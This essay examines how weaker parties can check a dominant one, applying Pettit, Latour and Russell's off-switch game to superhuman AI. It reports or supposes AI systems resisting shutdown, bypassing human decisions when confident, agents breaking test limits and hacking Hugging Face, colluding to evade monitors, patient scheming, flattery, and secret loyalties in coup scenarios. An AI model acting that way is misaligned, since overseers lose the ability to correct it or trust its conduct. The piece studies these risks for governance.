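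Models change their answers less readily when the question is meaningful. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three models discuss 50 questions about politics and society. A friendly or hostile tone greatly changed how much the models claimed to agree, but in more than 92% of comparisons they ended with the answer they started with. One model was therefore unlikely to dominate these groups by argument, but the models were also unlikely to learn anything from the discussion.

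On questions with correct answers, a model's resistance to group pressure depends on its ability. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) gave groups of models logic puzzles. When most of the group was wrong, stronger models in that majority corrected themselves about 30% to 34% of the time, while one weaker model did so only 3.6% of the time. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that models conform to a group most on the tasks they find hardest. This conformity would be a serious problem for a council whose strongest member was far more capable than the rest, because the others would find nearly every question hard.

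Weaker models can also influence stronger ones. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that adding a less capable model to a debate sometimes made the stronger model's answers worse. Whichever model influences the other, their agreement is poor evidence that they are right. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and Kumar, 2026) found that debate increased the rate of unanimous wrong answers by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points compared with having models reconsider on their own.

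### Beyond the tested range

None of these experiments included a party far more capable than any human. The most persuasive AI systems beat champion debaters by a few points on a 100-point scale, and only when they could write faster. Extending the trend from 2025 suggests that larger models would add little, since doubling a 12-point effect would take more than seven further tenfold increases in computing power. But that trend describes models that persuade mainly by supplying information, so it is no guide to the effect of a system that finds a different method. Differences in post-training had also already produced larger gains than the trend would suggest. Hackenburg and colleagues note that psychology may limit how far anyone can be persuaded, which would restrain even a superhuman AI in an honest conversation.

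Participants also had little at stake: a £1 bonus, an opinion on a survey or the price of a used bicycle. People whose harvest depended on the outcome would probably check more claims, consult their neighbours and refuse to decide on the same day. The operator would also try harder and could return to the same delegates for years, whereas most of these conversations happened once between strangers.

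The AI systems also had no stake of their own. Researchers told them which side to argue, or a client told them what to buy, and the experiment ended when they had finished. A party with its own aims would choose which questions to raise and when. It might be honest and accommodating in small decisions for ten years so that the others would trust it when the licence came up for renewal. The council's records would then show a helpful member that had never misled anyone, but a member with no such plan could leave the same records.

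## Checking a dominant party by dividing power

If a helpful member and a patient schemer can leave identical records, the river towns would be unwise to rely on a judgement of the operator's character for their safety. Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom directs attention to what the operator could do if it turned against the towns and who could stop it, which are easier to observe than character.

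### Why a kind master still dominates

Pettit argued that slaves do not become freer by flattering their master, because flattery changes his mood but not his power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if freedom is the absence of interference, slaves whose master leaves them alone have a good deal of it. Under that definition, learning to flatter him could make them freer. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) repeats the more familiar example of a spouse who praises a bad-tempered partner to avoid an outburst. This may work for years, but the spouse can never stop, and the partner decides each day whether the praise was enough.

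People can also escape interference through luck or wariness and still be subject to someone's power, according to an earlier entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on AI systems that humans can override, takes up Pettit's distinction between people who avoid interference because the powerful are fond of them and people who are safe whatever the powerful feel. The towns would be in the first group, protected only by luck, if they got their water just because the operator's chief executive grew up on a farm.

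Interference is not always domination, either. An alcoholic may be grateful to a friend who locks the drinks cupboard. When a court cuts the towns' water in a drought, under a law they helped to write and can appeal against, it interferes with them but does not dominate them.

Critics object that the capacity to interfere is everywhere. Any army's commander could in principle stage a coup, so even the citizens of a stable democracy would count as unfree. Republicans can accept that this threatens freedom but consider the threat small, because the commander would need thousands of soldiers to obey. On this view, how well people are protected depends on how many others would have to cooperate with someone trying to dominate them.

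### Law, divided offices and the right to object

Pettit called the remedy "antipower", meaning control that people have over those who hold power over them. Hamilton reports that Pettit saw three ways to create it: protect the weak against the resources of the powerful, regulate how the powerful use those resources, or give the weak resources of their own. On the river, a court could guarantee the towns 50 units of summer water, the licence could forbid releases at harvest time, or the towns could build a reservoir.

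A state strong enough to do this for the towns could also dominate them. In his 1997 book *Republicanism*, Pettit therefore wanted governments to act through general laws announced in advance, so that no official could single out a victim. He wanted different people to make the laws, carry them out and judge disputes, so that nobody could rewrite a law to win a case. He also wanted those affected by a decision to be able to contest it. To do so, they need to know the official reasons, have somewhere to complain, and be heard by someone with the authority to change the result.

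The last of these is easy to provide in name only. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, describes a procedure by which national parliaments can object that a draft European law deals with something better left to member states. If enough of them object within eight weeks, the European Commission must review the draft but may keep it unchanged. In 2012, objections from twelve parliaments passed the threshold for the first time, over a draft regulation on the right to collective action. The Commission withdrew the draft, explaining that it lacked support in the Council, where national governments vote. The parliaments apparently got what they wanted because the Council, which has a real veto, did not support the draft either.

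Latour's assembly also separates its powers and lets losers come back, but it relies on the participants to respect these arrangements. Pettit's test is whether the strongest participant could get away with ignoring them. Applying this test does not require an authority that knows the truth about the river, so his theory avoids what Harman calls truth politics. Like believers in power politics, Pettit thought that it takes strength to restrain strength. But he wanted people to arrange that strength in advance and put it under law, and he could say that a dominated party had been wronged even if nobody helped it.

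### Pressure from those shut out

Where no such arrangement exists, the weaker parties may have to force the stronger one to accept it. Fung proposed four principles for when people who believe in deliberation may do this. He modelled them on civil disobedience, in which people break a law to make the legal order more just. *Fidelity* means staying loyal to deliberation even when it produces some bad decisions. *Charity* means assuming opponents will argue in good faith until they show otherwise. *Exhaustion* means trying persuasion before anything else, and *proportionality* means using more pressure only as opponents reject deliberation more completely.

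| Situation | What Fung's principles allow |
|---|---|
| Rough equality, and everyone is willing to deliberate | Persuasion only |
| Inequality, but everyone is willing | Appeals to the stronger side to accept measures that offset its advantages, and efforts to recruit missing groups |
| Inequality, and the stronger side is unwilling but could be moved | Publicity, political pressure and, if those fail, civil disobedience, all aimed at starting fair talks |
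| The stronger side cannot be moved | Any tactic that ordinary democratic politics permits |

Fung's main example of the third situation is a 21-day occupation of Harvard University's administrative offices in 2001 by students and workers who wanted higher pay for the lowest-paid staff. The university's president replied that coercion had no place in an institution that relies on discussion. Fung answered that Harvard did not set wages by discussion. It had appointed a committee of three administrators and five professors, with no students or hourly workers. The committee found the university's pay fair, and Harvard treated its report as final. After the occupation, Harvard set up a new committee of nineteen, including four students and three union members. It found pay inadequate and recommended raising the minimum hourly wage from $10.83 to $11.30 and holding outside contractors to a comparable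 standard.

The occupation worked because it drew national attention to a university that cared about its reputation. The protesters could not have forced Harvard to pay anyone more, but they could make refusing to talk embarrassing. In the table's last row, where a dominant party would belong, Fung's principles allow the weaker side to bargain, protest and confront, but do not give it any leverage over that party.

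### The arithmetic of coalitions

Suppose that each member's strength on the river could be measured on a single scale and that the side with the larger total always won. The operator has 45, the towns and the biologists have 20 each, and the oyster growers, who now have a seat, have 15. The three smaller members have 55 together, so they can block the operator if they combine.

However, they need all three, because any two have at most 40. The operator needs only one ally. Even with the growers, the smallest member, it has 60 against 40. It can also offer an ally more than an equal split among the smaller members would. Suppose the winning side will have 99 units of water to share. If the smaller members split it equally, they get 33 each. The operator could offer the growers 34 and keep 65. The towns and the biologists could raise the growers' share to 35, but they would then get 32 each,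 and the operator could make its next offer to one of them.

The three could also lose without anyone changing sides, because allies duplicate work, argue and wait for one another. If this wastes more than about 18% of their combined strength of 55, they become weaker than the operator, which has 45.

If the operator has 60 from the start, all the others combined have only 40, so no coalition of them can outweigh it. Promises to stand together, better communication and a fair division of the winnings would have helped if the operator had 45, but they make no difference here. The others can only hope that the operator's own engineers and suppliers desert it, as Latour thought allies sometimes do.

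The others should therefore act before the operator becomes dominant. If its strength grows by 10% a year while theirs stays at 55 in total, it will have 49.5 after one year, 54.5 after two and 59.9 after three. In the first year, the others might make it sell half its dams to a separate company. Each company would then have 22.5 and would need at least two allies to win. After three years, the operator would be stronger than all the others combined, so they would need its consent to force the sale. Even an early sale would achieve little if the two companies secretly acted together, since they would have 45 again and need only one ally.

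Fung's principles of charity and exhaustion fit this timetable badly. They require the towns to assume good faith and keep talking until talk has failed, and three years of pleasant meetings would be long enough for the operator to overtake the towns. Pettit's theory justifies acting sooner, because the operator's growing capacity is already a reason for complaint. But breaking up a company that has harmed nobody is hard to defend to its owners, and an operator that sees the attempt coming may try to become dominant faster. A general law limiting how much of any river one company may control would be fairer than a measure aimed at the operator, and easier to pass while no company is near the limit.

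Real strength does not add up this neatly, and nobody on the river could tell a strength of 54 from one of 56, which is a reason to leave a wide margin.

### Who dominates when the powerful party is a machine

Hamilton applied Pettit's definition to the algorithms that choose advertisements and social media posts. In one example, a man shopping for an engagement ring uses a private browser window so that advertisements will not give away the surprise. Nobody has interfered with him, but he has changed his behaviour to suit a system he cannot control. Users could delete their accounts, but Hamilton doubts that this gives them much antipower. Leaving can mean giving up most of the internet, and those who leave still live under politicians chosen by voters who kept their accounts.

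According to Hamilton, the philosophers Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram argue that algorithms could reduce domination because an algorithm has no will of its own and removes the official's discretion, along with the official's moods and pride. They add that citizens must be able to challenge the algorithm's decisions, since otherwise it might only pass on its makers' will. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) likewise places responsibility with the people who decide how an AI behaves. For example, when a self-driving car will not exceed a certain speed, whoever set the limit constrains the passenger through the car.

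Five AI systems under one company's control therefore count as a single party, whatever their names, as long as the company really does control them. A superhuman AI that pursued its own aims would be another party, and republicans could accuse it directly of domination. The same standard would also apply to human power over AI. *The Veto Variable* notes that a human power to override an AI at any time and for any reason is itself arbitrary, which would matter if the AI were the kind of being that domination can wrong.

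Rost considers an AI that far exceeds human abilities and holds public office within constitutional limits. Republicans usually respond to a dominating institution by narrowing its mandate or replacing its officials. Rost argues that these reforms don't address domination that comes from the difference in capability. They also depend on safeguards that would tend to fail together. A central bank that explains its decisions badly still has to answer to legislators, who can change its leadership. These checks are separate because legislators, with help from their own economists, can judge the bank's work. If nobody could judge an AI's work, then its explanations, its testimony and the threat of replacing it would all lose their value at once.

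### Several comparable systems

Rost analyses a single AI but suggests that any workable arrangement would need several, with different objectives, to check one another. The economic argument for having several is that people could leave one that treated them badly. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a selfish AI that is stronger than humans and can choose between trading with them and stealing from them. If people can move to a rival, an AI that takes everything loses future income by driving them away, so it limits what it takes. If they cannot leave, it still takes only part of what they make, because they can threaten to produce no more than they need to survive. Both results hold only if the AI wants what people produce.

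States might also keep one another from pulling ahead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence, modelled on nuclear deterrence, in which any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position. Like the break-up of the dam company, sabotage has to happen early, so rivals must notice a project while they can still damage it. This deterrence would keep power divided among governments, but it would not protect citizens from their own government.

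The main objection to relying on several systems is that they may cooperate against people. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that AI systems can collude even if no developer intends it, because they may learn that collusion benefits them, as firms sometimes do. Collusion could also help them get past safeguards that depend on one system checking another. They might collude without exchanging messages a human would recognise, so separate ownership would not rule it out. Systems with similar training might also make the same mistakes, which would weaken the check even if all were honest.

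Rivalry between systems could reward the ambition it is meant to restrain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that systems that do not put gaining power first are likely to lose influence to those that do. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) conjectures that if even one of several highly capable systems has an incentive to seize power, it could destabilise the rest. Humans who hoped to play the systems off against each other would also have to trust one another, since each faction might fear that another would use an AI against it.

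Even honest competition might leave people without influence. Suppose five rival AI systems have a strength of 18 each and humanity has 10. Any three systems have 54 together, while the other two have only 46 even with human support. No system is dominant, but human support never changes a result. With four systems of 22.5 each, people would decide every contest in which two systems opposed the other two. So a balance among AI systems protects people only if the rivals sometimes need human support. Athens conquered Melos even though Sparta was a well-matched rival.

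### When institutions stop needing people

Humanity's share could fall to 10 without any system trying to take the rest. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people to function. Voting and consumer choice are the visible means of control, but this dependence may matter more. States need workers to tax, officials to administer laws and soldiers to fight, which has given rulers a reason to provide schools and extend political rights. Dictators also need police officers, who can refuse orders, and as a last resort a population can revolt.

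AI systems that did this work better and more cheaply would remove that reason. Companies that kept humans in charge would lose business to those that did not, and governments would fear falling behind others. Each replacement could be sensible and popular. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that people might even grow richer for a time while losing control over what the economy produces. In a worse case, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares AI systems to invasive species, because developers design them to do what people do. A predator depends on its prey for food, but an invader that occupies the same niche as another species can wipe it out without losing anything it needs.

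Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. These states can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and their untaxed citizens take less part in politics. Norway is a hopeful exception. It was a well-established democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which supports building safeguards before the money arrives. But Norway still taxes its citizens and relies on them to staff its police and courts, so its experience cannot show whether democracy would last if the state needed neither their taxes nor their labour.

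The economy, culture and the state might correct one another, as separate branches of government do, but Kulveit and colleagues think their influence on one another can just as easily do harm. Tobacco companies, for instance, used their money for decades to shape both laws and public attitudes. An attempted correction can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes the profits of AI companies and pays everyone an income, it replaces lost wages, but citizens then depend on the state for money while the state no longer depends on them. In Pettit's terms, the state could still be their master even if the payments were generous.

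Their proposals include measuring how many important decisions AI systems make, requiring human oversight of critical ones, taxing AI revenue and developing AI delegates that represent people faithfully. They expect most limits on AI influence to be stopgaps, because the more wealth people forgo under a limit, the stronger their incentive to evade it. Countries that adopted such limits alone might also fall behind others. They write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

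*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they combine uninterrupted progress in AI with a steady loss of human influence, and these two trends might not go together. AI development depends on power stations, chip factories and political order, and a society that was failing its people might also fail to maintain these, at least until machines could do all of that work.

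### Seizing power with a loyal workforce

A small group could also exploit the same change deliberately. In their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar start from the fact that coups have always needed many people's cooperation. If AI systems could replace soldiers and officials, the commander in the republicans' example would no longer need to worry whether people would obey.

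Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three sources of danger. Leaders could openly deploy AI systems loyal to them personally instead of to the law. Someone inside an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty, which might go unnoticed as those models spread through the government and the army. Or a few people could gain exclusive access to AI capable enough to plan a takeover, develop weapons or break into other institutions' computers.

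They propose rules under which AI systems refuse to help with a coup and military systems follow the law rather than an individual leader. This would give machines something like a soldier's ability to refuse an unlawful order. But whoever controls a model's training could remove that refusal, so they also propose audits for hidden loyalties and security strong enough to stop insiders from tampering. Companies would disclose what their models can do and what rules govern them. Several independent institutions would have access to advanced AI, so that no small group had exclusive access.

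Sharing access is the most direct way to prevent dominance, but it conflicts with keeping dangerous systems away from people who would misuse them. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios in November that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than those they have released. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told Mills that these models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the models could be released safely. Some inside and outside the companies were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

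OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. Both companies may be sincere, but to the public these are assurances from powerful parties about their own conduct.

Keeping the strongest models internal would protect the public from criminals who might use them and from some accidents, but it would also create the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about. More than one company has such models, which gives some protection, although most people have no say in any of them. If a company used its best models mainly to build better ones, its lead over everyone else could grow while its public products barely changed. A government or a rival would have trouble telling whether the company was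 still at 45 or had reached 60, unless it had the right to inspect the unreleased models and staff who could understand the findings.

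## Whether a superhuman AI should be a party to the negotiation or be built to defer

Inspectors and rival institutions restrain a strong party from outside. Nobody can choose the goals of a rival state or a dam company, but people build AI systems and could try to build one that leaves final decisions to humans. They could also treat a superhuman AI as Latour treated rivers and viruses, as a new member whose claims the collective has to hear. Kruger contrasted these two proposals, taking the deferential machine from *Human Compatible* (2019), by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the new member from *Politics of Nature*.

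### AI as the assembly's assistant

Kruger began with a modest role, in which AI helps people meet Latour's four requirements. For perplexity, he borrowed Russell's example of satellite photographs, which cover the whole surface of the Earth and which Russell estimated would take more than thirty million people to examine. Software can turn them into searchable records of crops, migrations and economic activity, and so draw attention to things no human would have noticed. For consultation, a good AI assistant could give everyone the legal and political advice that only the very rich can now afford. Fact-checking software could test what spokespersons say.

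Kruger's example for ranking was airline computers, which at first only drew up flight schedules but are now taking over rerouting planes and rebooking passengers when something goes wrong. He had no doubt that AI could do similar work in allocating public money. For institution, he mentioned algorithms that infer people's preferences from how they have arranged their surroundings, and software that removes social media posts that break agreed standards.

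The last two requirements suit AI less well than the first two. An airline knows that it wants to get its passengers home cheaply, but the river council has to decide whether salmon matter more than irrigation. Inferring preferences from existing arrangements is also risky when those arrangements reflect the parties' relative strength. An algorithm that studied the river might infer that the towns want 25 units of summer water, when they accepted that amount only because their fallback was 20.

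Kruger acknowledged that AI can also amplify deception, as it has in elections. But even if the system were honest, a council that relied on it for everything would rejoin the two powers that Latour had kept apart. The same software would decide whether a crate of dead oysters deserved attention, check the growers' evidence, propose a ranking and monitor the result.

### AI as a member with a claim of its own

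Kruger thought the assistant's role left out the harder case of an AI with its own goals, so he applied the four requirements again to such an AI. It meets Latour's test of reality because it will not go away. The collective must then hear the case for including it, and Kruger thought that if a virus or a rising sea can have a voice, an AI certainly can. When ranking it, people should neither exclude it nor let it pursue its interests unchecked. Laws and industry standards would settle its place for the time being, and a later cycle would revise them if AI reached human level.

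Kruger saw a practical benefit in this openness, since a recognised member cannot easily go unnoticed. People who know that a system tracks their preferences and tailors its messages to them can take that into account when they read the messages.

An AI would be an unusual member, though, because it can state its own case, perhaps better than anyone else in the room. A virus needs scientists to speak for it, and other scientists can question their instruments. Latour's advice to doubt every spokesperson still applies to an AI, because what it says it wants may reflect what its makers trained it to say. If the dam operator had built the AI, giving it a seat on the river council might effectively give the operator a second seat.

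### The quarrel with Russell

Russell thought AI research had gone wrong by defining an intelligent machine as one that achieves its own objectives, because a very capable machine could pursue them at people's expense. He proposed three design principles instead. A machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible, it should start out uncertain about what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them should be human behaviour.

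Kruger objected that Russell was defending a pure human nature against the machines that human culture had produced. Latour had denied that any pure nature exists, including a human one. Appealing to a pure human nature would therefore cut the discussion short, as the scientist returning to Plato's cave does with facts, and Russell would be practising what Harman calls truth politics.

Russell's second principle answers much of this, because a machine that does not know what people want, and has to keep finding out, is not imposing a theory of the good life on them. Kruger acknowledged that Russell was open about this uncertainty. He also reported Russell's narrower claim that people who disagree about how to live would still agree that they don't want to be subservient to a superhuman AI indifferent to their preferences. This claim is closer to the republican complaint about domination than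 to a doctrine of human nature, and someone could accept it without believing that humans have a fixed nature.

The objection is stronger against the first principle, which settles in advance whose preferences count. Under that principle, the salmon matter only as far as people care about them, whereas Latour wanted the collective to decide for itself who or what counts as a member. The principle also gives little guidance when people want incompatible things. The towns, the biologists and the operator all have preferences about the same 100 units of water. A machine serving all of them would have to decide how much weight to give each one's preferences, which is the ranking Latour had given to the assembly. It could not learn the right weights by observing their behaviour.

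### Who restarts the cycle

Kruger nevertheless conceded Russell's main fear. If Latour's process reduces to power politics, as Harman suspects, a sufficiently powerful AI could take it over, leaving "only one actant in town". Kruger saw an early stage of this in Dave Eggers's novel *The Circle*, in which people have to live completely transparent lives while a company records and regulates their smallest actions.

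Kruger's remedy, drawn from Latour, was that the political cycle must never stall. Nobody may stop it by appealing to a pure human good, and no powerful AI may take it over. Kruger ended by asking whether humans could rediscover contributions of their own that would secure them a dignified place in the common world.

However, a dominant party can stop later rounds of negotiation from undoing earlier ones even when every meeting goes ahead. The river council could meet every autumn, hear every newcomer, rank all the claims and publish a review, while a dominant AI got the schedule it wanted each time.

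If the cycle did stall, someone would have to restart it. The excluded can ask for a new round but cannot force one. Latour assigned the task to the state, but a dominant AI could defeat the state too. Restarting the cycle would then be up to the AI, and the other members would depend on its goodwill, like people with a kind master.

Timing is also a problem. Kruger expected the collective to revise its rules when AI reached human level, and he noted Russell's worry that this would be too late. If a council met once a year, an AI working in seconds could settle hundreds of matters between meetings, some of them permanently. Human contributions would not solve this either. Like trade, they would protect people only while the AI needed what people offered.

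The remedy therefore depends on an AI that will accept correction even though nobody can force it to, and Latour's procedure cannot supply one. Russell's proposal is an attempt to build such an AI.

### When a machine does better to ask

In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing suggested that people might keep intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". A capable machine has a reason to prevent this even without a built-in survival instinct because, as Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, examines what could give a machine a reason to leave its off switch alone.

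Their game has one human and one robot. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but is unsure whether a certain action would be good for her. It can act immediately without consulting her, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or tell her its plan and wait for her to either allow the action or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot controls a dam and is considering an early release of water. It believes the release is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2 on average. If the human knows which value is correct, she will allow a good release and stop a bad one, so waiting for her decision is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6 on average. The robot does best to wait, and it has no reason to resist if she presses the off switch, because her pressing it means the release would have been a mistake.

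The result depends on her decision being informative. If lightning sometimes cut the power instead, waiting for the storm to pass could never be better than both acting immediately and switching off, since its value would be a weighted average of theirs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a fully rational human the robot never loses by waiting, and that it strictly gains if it thinks the action could turn out good or bad, even if it is highly confident that the action is good.

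Suppose the robot has gathered more data and now gives the good outcome a probability of 0.95. It also expects the human to choose wrongly 15% of the time, whether the outcome would be good or bad. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20, or 8.5. Waiting for her decision has an expected value of 0.95 × 0.85 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.15 × 20, or about 7.9. The human would block good releases so much more often than bad ones that a robot devoted to her interests would do better to bypass her.

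The table extends the example to other levels of confidence. Its last column gives the highest human error rate at which waiting is still at least as good as the robot's other options.

| Probability the robot gives to +10 | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting, if she errs 15% of the time | Highest error rate at which waiting is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 3.9 | 43% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 6.2 | 33% |
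| 0.95 | 8.5 | 7.9 | 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 8.4 | 2% |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 8.5 | 0.2% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a general version of this trade-off for a robot whose beliefs about an action's value follow a bell curve. The advantage of waiting is

*σ*² × *r* − |*μ*| × *c*

where *μ* is the robot's best guess at the value and *σ*² is the variance of its belief, a measure of how unsure it is. The term *r* measures how much more likely the human is to allow an action as it gets better, and *c* is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty and good human judgement favour waiting. A robot that is nearly sure, and expects an unreliable human to overrule it often, will not wait. Their illustration is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

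The toddler example is worrying for anyone hoping to control a superhuman AI. As such a system learned more about people, it would grow more confident about what they want. As it became more capable, their judgement would look worse compared with its own. Both changes would weaken its reason to defer, so a machine built this way would defer least when it was most powerful.

If the machine's confidence were justified, this might do no harm, since it would be giving people what they wanted. But if it gave the good outcome a probability of 0.95 when the true figure was 0.6, it would act at once and lose 2 on average, whereas asking the same fallible human would have gained 3.9. People would find it hard to tell whether the machine's confidence was justified, just as the farmers cannot tell a sound irrigation chart from a misleading one.

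Designers could try to keep the machine permanently unsure about human preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that a machine made much more uncertain than that becomes ineffective. The loss grows when the machine has more actions to choose from, as a very capable one would. The researchers also noted that their model leaves out other ways the machine could learn about human preferences. If it had one, it might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself whether to stop.

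### What each side cannot see

Later papers relaxed the game's assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allowed for any pattern of robot beliefs and human errors, and showed that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) has the human communicate her preferences before the robot decides. If she is not fully rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, but uncertainty does not guarantee that it will.

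In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a human and an AI want the same outcome and play as well as possible, but the AI sometimes avoids being shut down because each knows things the other does not. Suppose the dam's AI learns from a gauge that a wall is about to crack and has no quick way to tell the human. The human knows that people are working downstream and would sensibly refuse a release. An AI that cared about the same people might do best to ask in doubtful cases and open the gates without asking when the gauge reading is alarming.

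In that model, more communication between the human and the AI never makes the two worse off overall, but a limited amount can make the AI defer less. A council that required its AI to explain every proposal might therefore get better decisions without making the AI more deferential. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) argues that earlier models of machines learning human preferences covered what the human wants but neglected what the AI knows about the world that the human does not. With a superhuman AI, the human's gap in knowledge about the world would probably be larger than the AI's gap in knowledge about what the human wants.

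### Whose hand is on the switch

The game has only one human, although Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that she could represent the whole human race, whereas the river case has several humans who disagree. If the operator holds the switch, an AI that defers perfectly will flood the towns' fields when the operator tells it to. Deference then moves the danger of domination from the machine to whoever controls it, so divided power remains necessary even if Russell's design works. A switch that any member could press would protect the towns from a flood, but it would also let the operator veto every change to the existing schedule.

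Republican theorists such as Pettit would also worry that the robot in the game can always disable its off switch, and could do so if it stopped calculating that deferring is better. Defenders of the design could answer that a machine's deference follows from the purpose its builders gave it, whereas a master's mood is arbitrary. That is a good answer if the builders can check that they gave the machine the purpose they intended and the machine cannot later rewrite it.

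### How well present systems keep to their limits

Recent evidence suggests that builders cannot yet check this reliably. According to the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), several AI agents made by OpenAI went beyond the limits of a test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In the letter, the chair of a parliamentary committee asked the British minister for AI whether voluntary commitments by AI companies were still sufficient.

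OpenAI has since tightened its safeguards. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, says the company keeps models in isolated environments during research, tests and closely monitors those its staff use, and adds defences against misuse when it releases a model to the public. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the July incident had shown that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models, and that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable ones. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing certain kinds of advanced training. It describes a full safety case, like those other safety-critical industries use, as a goal.

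The British government's AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended, and that incidents, including one in its own testing, show that they sometimes don't. Developers therefore rely on monitors, and often use one advanced AI to review another's actions and written reasoning. The institute's tests indicate that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

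None of this tests Russell's principles directly, because developers train today's agents largely on human text and on rewards for completing tasks, rather than giving them the single, uncertain objective of the off-switch game. The incidents also cannot show how often systems break their limits, because nobody can count the cases that went unnoticed. But they do bear on the principles' assumption that engineers can give a machine the disposition they choose. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a letter in which the institute's leaders told the British prime minister that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend, and no reliable evidence that current techniques can keep more capable systems safe.

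AI systems are also doing more of the work to build their successors. Faisal reports that OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at roughly twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. If this continues, people who want the next system to defer will depend partly on the current one to build it that way.

A system can also escape control without breaking any limit. Some sociologists who follow Latour use "power-seeking" for anything that tends to extend its future ability to act or to control others, whether or not it has intentions. In this sense, a popular chatbot seeks power along with the data centres, investors and users that sustain it. It flatters people, they return, and their conversations help to train a more capable version. Fewer and fewer people would then be willing to press the off switch, even though nobody has disabled it. The definition is so broad that it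 puts a well-liked product in the same category as an agent that evades its monitors, although the two call for different responses. But it draws attention to dependence, which the off-switch game leaves out by assuming that the human loses only the proposed action when she presses the switch.

### The demand that humans keep control

Political leaders have given a firmer answer than Kruger did on whether a superhuman AI should be a party to the negotiation or be built to defer. In September, *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) responded to a joint statement by heads of state, "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Brakel, who directs policy at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, wanted immediate limits on companies' use of AI to improve AI.

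On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, set out four guardrails that he wanted countries to agree on:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers disclose the risks they know about and report incidents quickly.
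- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham hopes to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He warned that AI development might soon involve little or no human work, and that people might then be unable to understand or control how AI improved itself.

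The off-switch game's robot, which chooses to wait, would satisfy only part of the first guardrail, because people must also be able to see what is going wrong and intervene whatever the machine prefers. The guardrail is the stronger protection by Pettit's standard, but the institute's findings cast the most doubt on it. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations".

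One way to keep intervention possible is to limit how far AI systems exceed human abilities. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes the company's proposal that developers agree on thresholds for this difference and demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The thresholds would rise as people became more capable and more confident in the safeguards. The off-switch game offers some support for this, because a machine has more reason to consult people whose judgement is nearly as good as its own. OpenAI did not specify the exact thresholds. It argued that a company holding back alone could lose ground to its competitors, so the plan needs agreement among the parties that have most to gain by breaking it.

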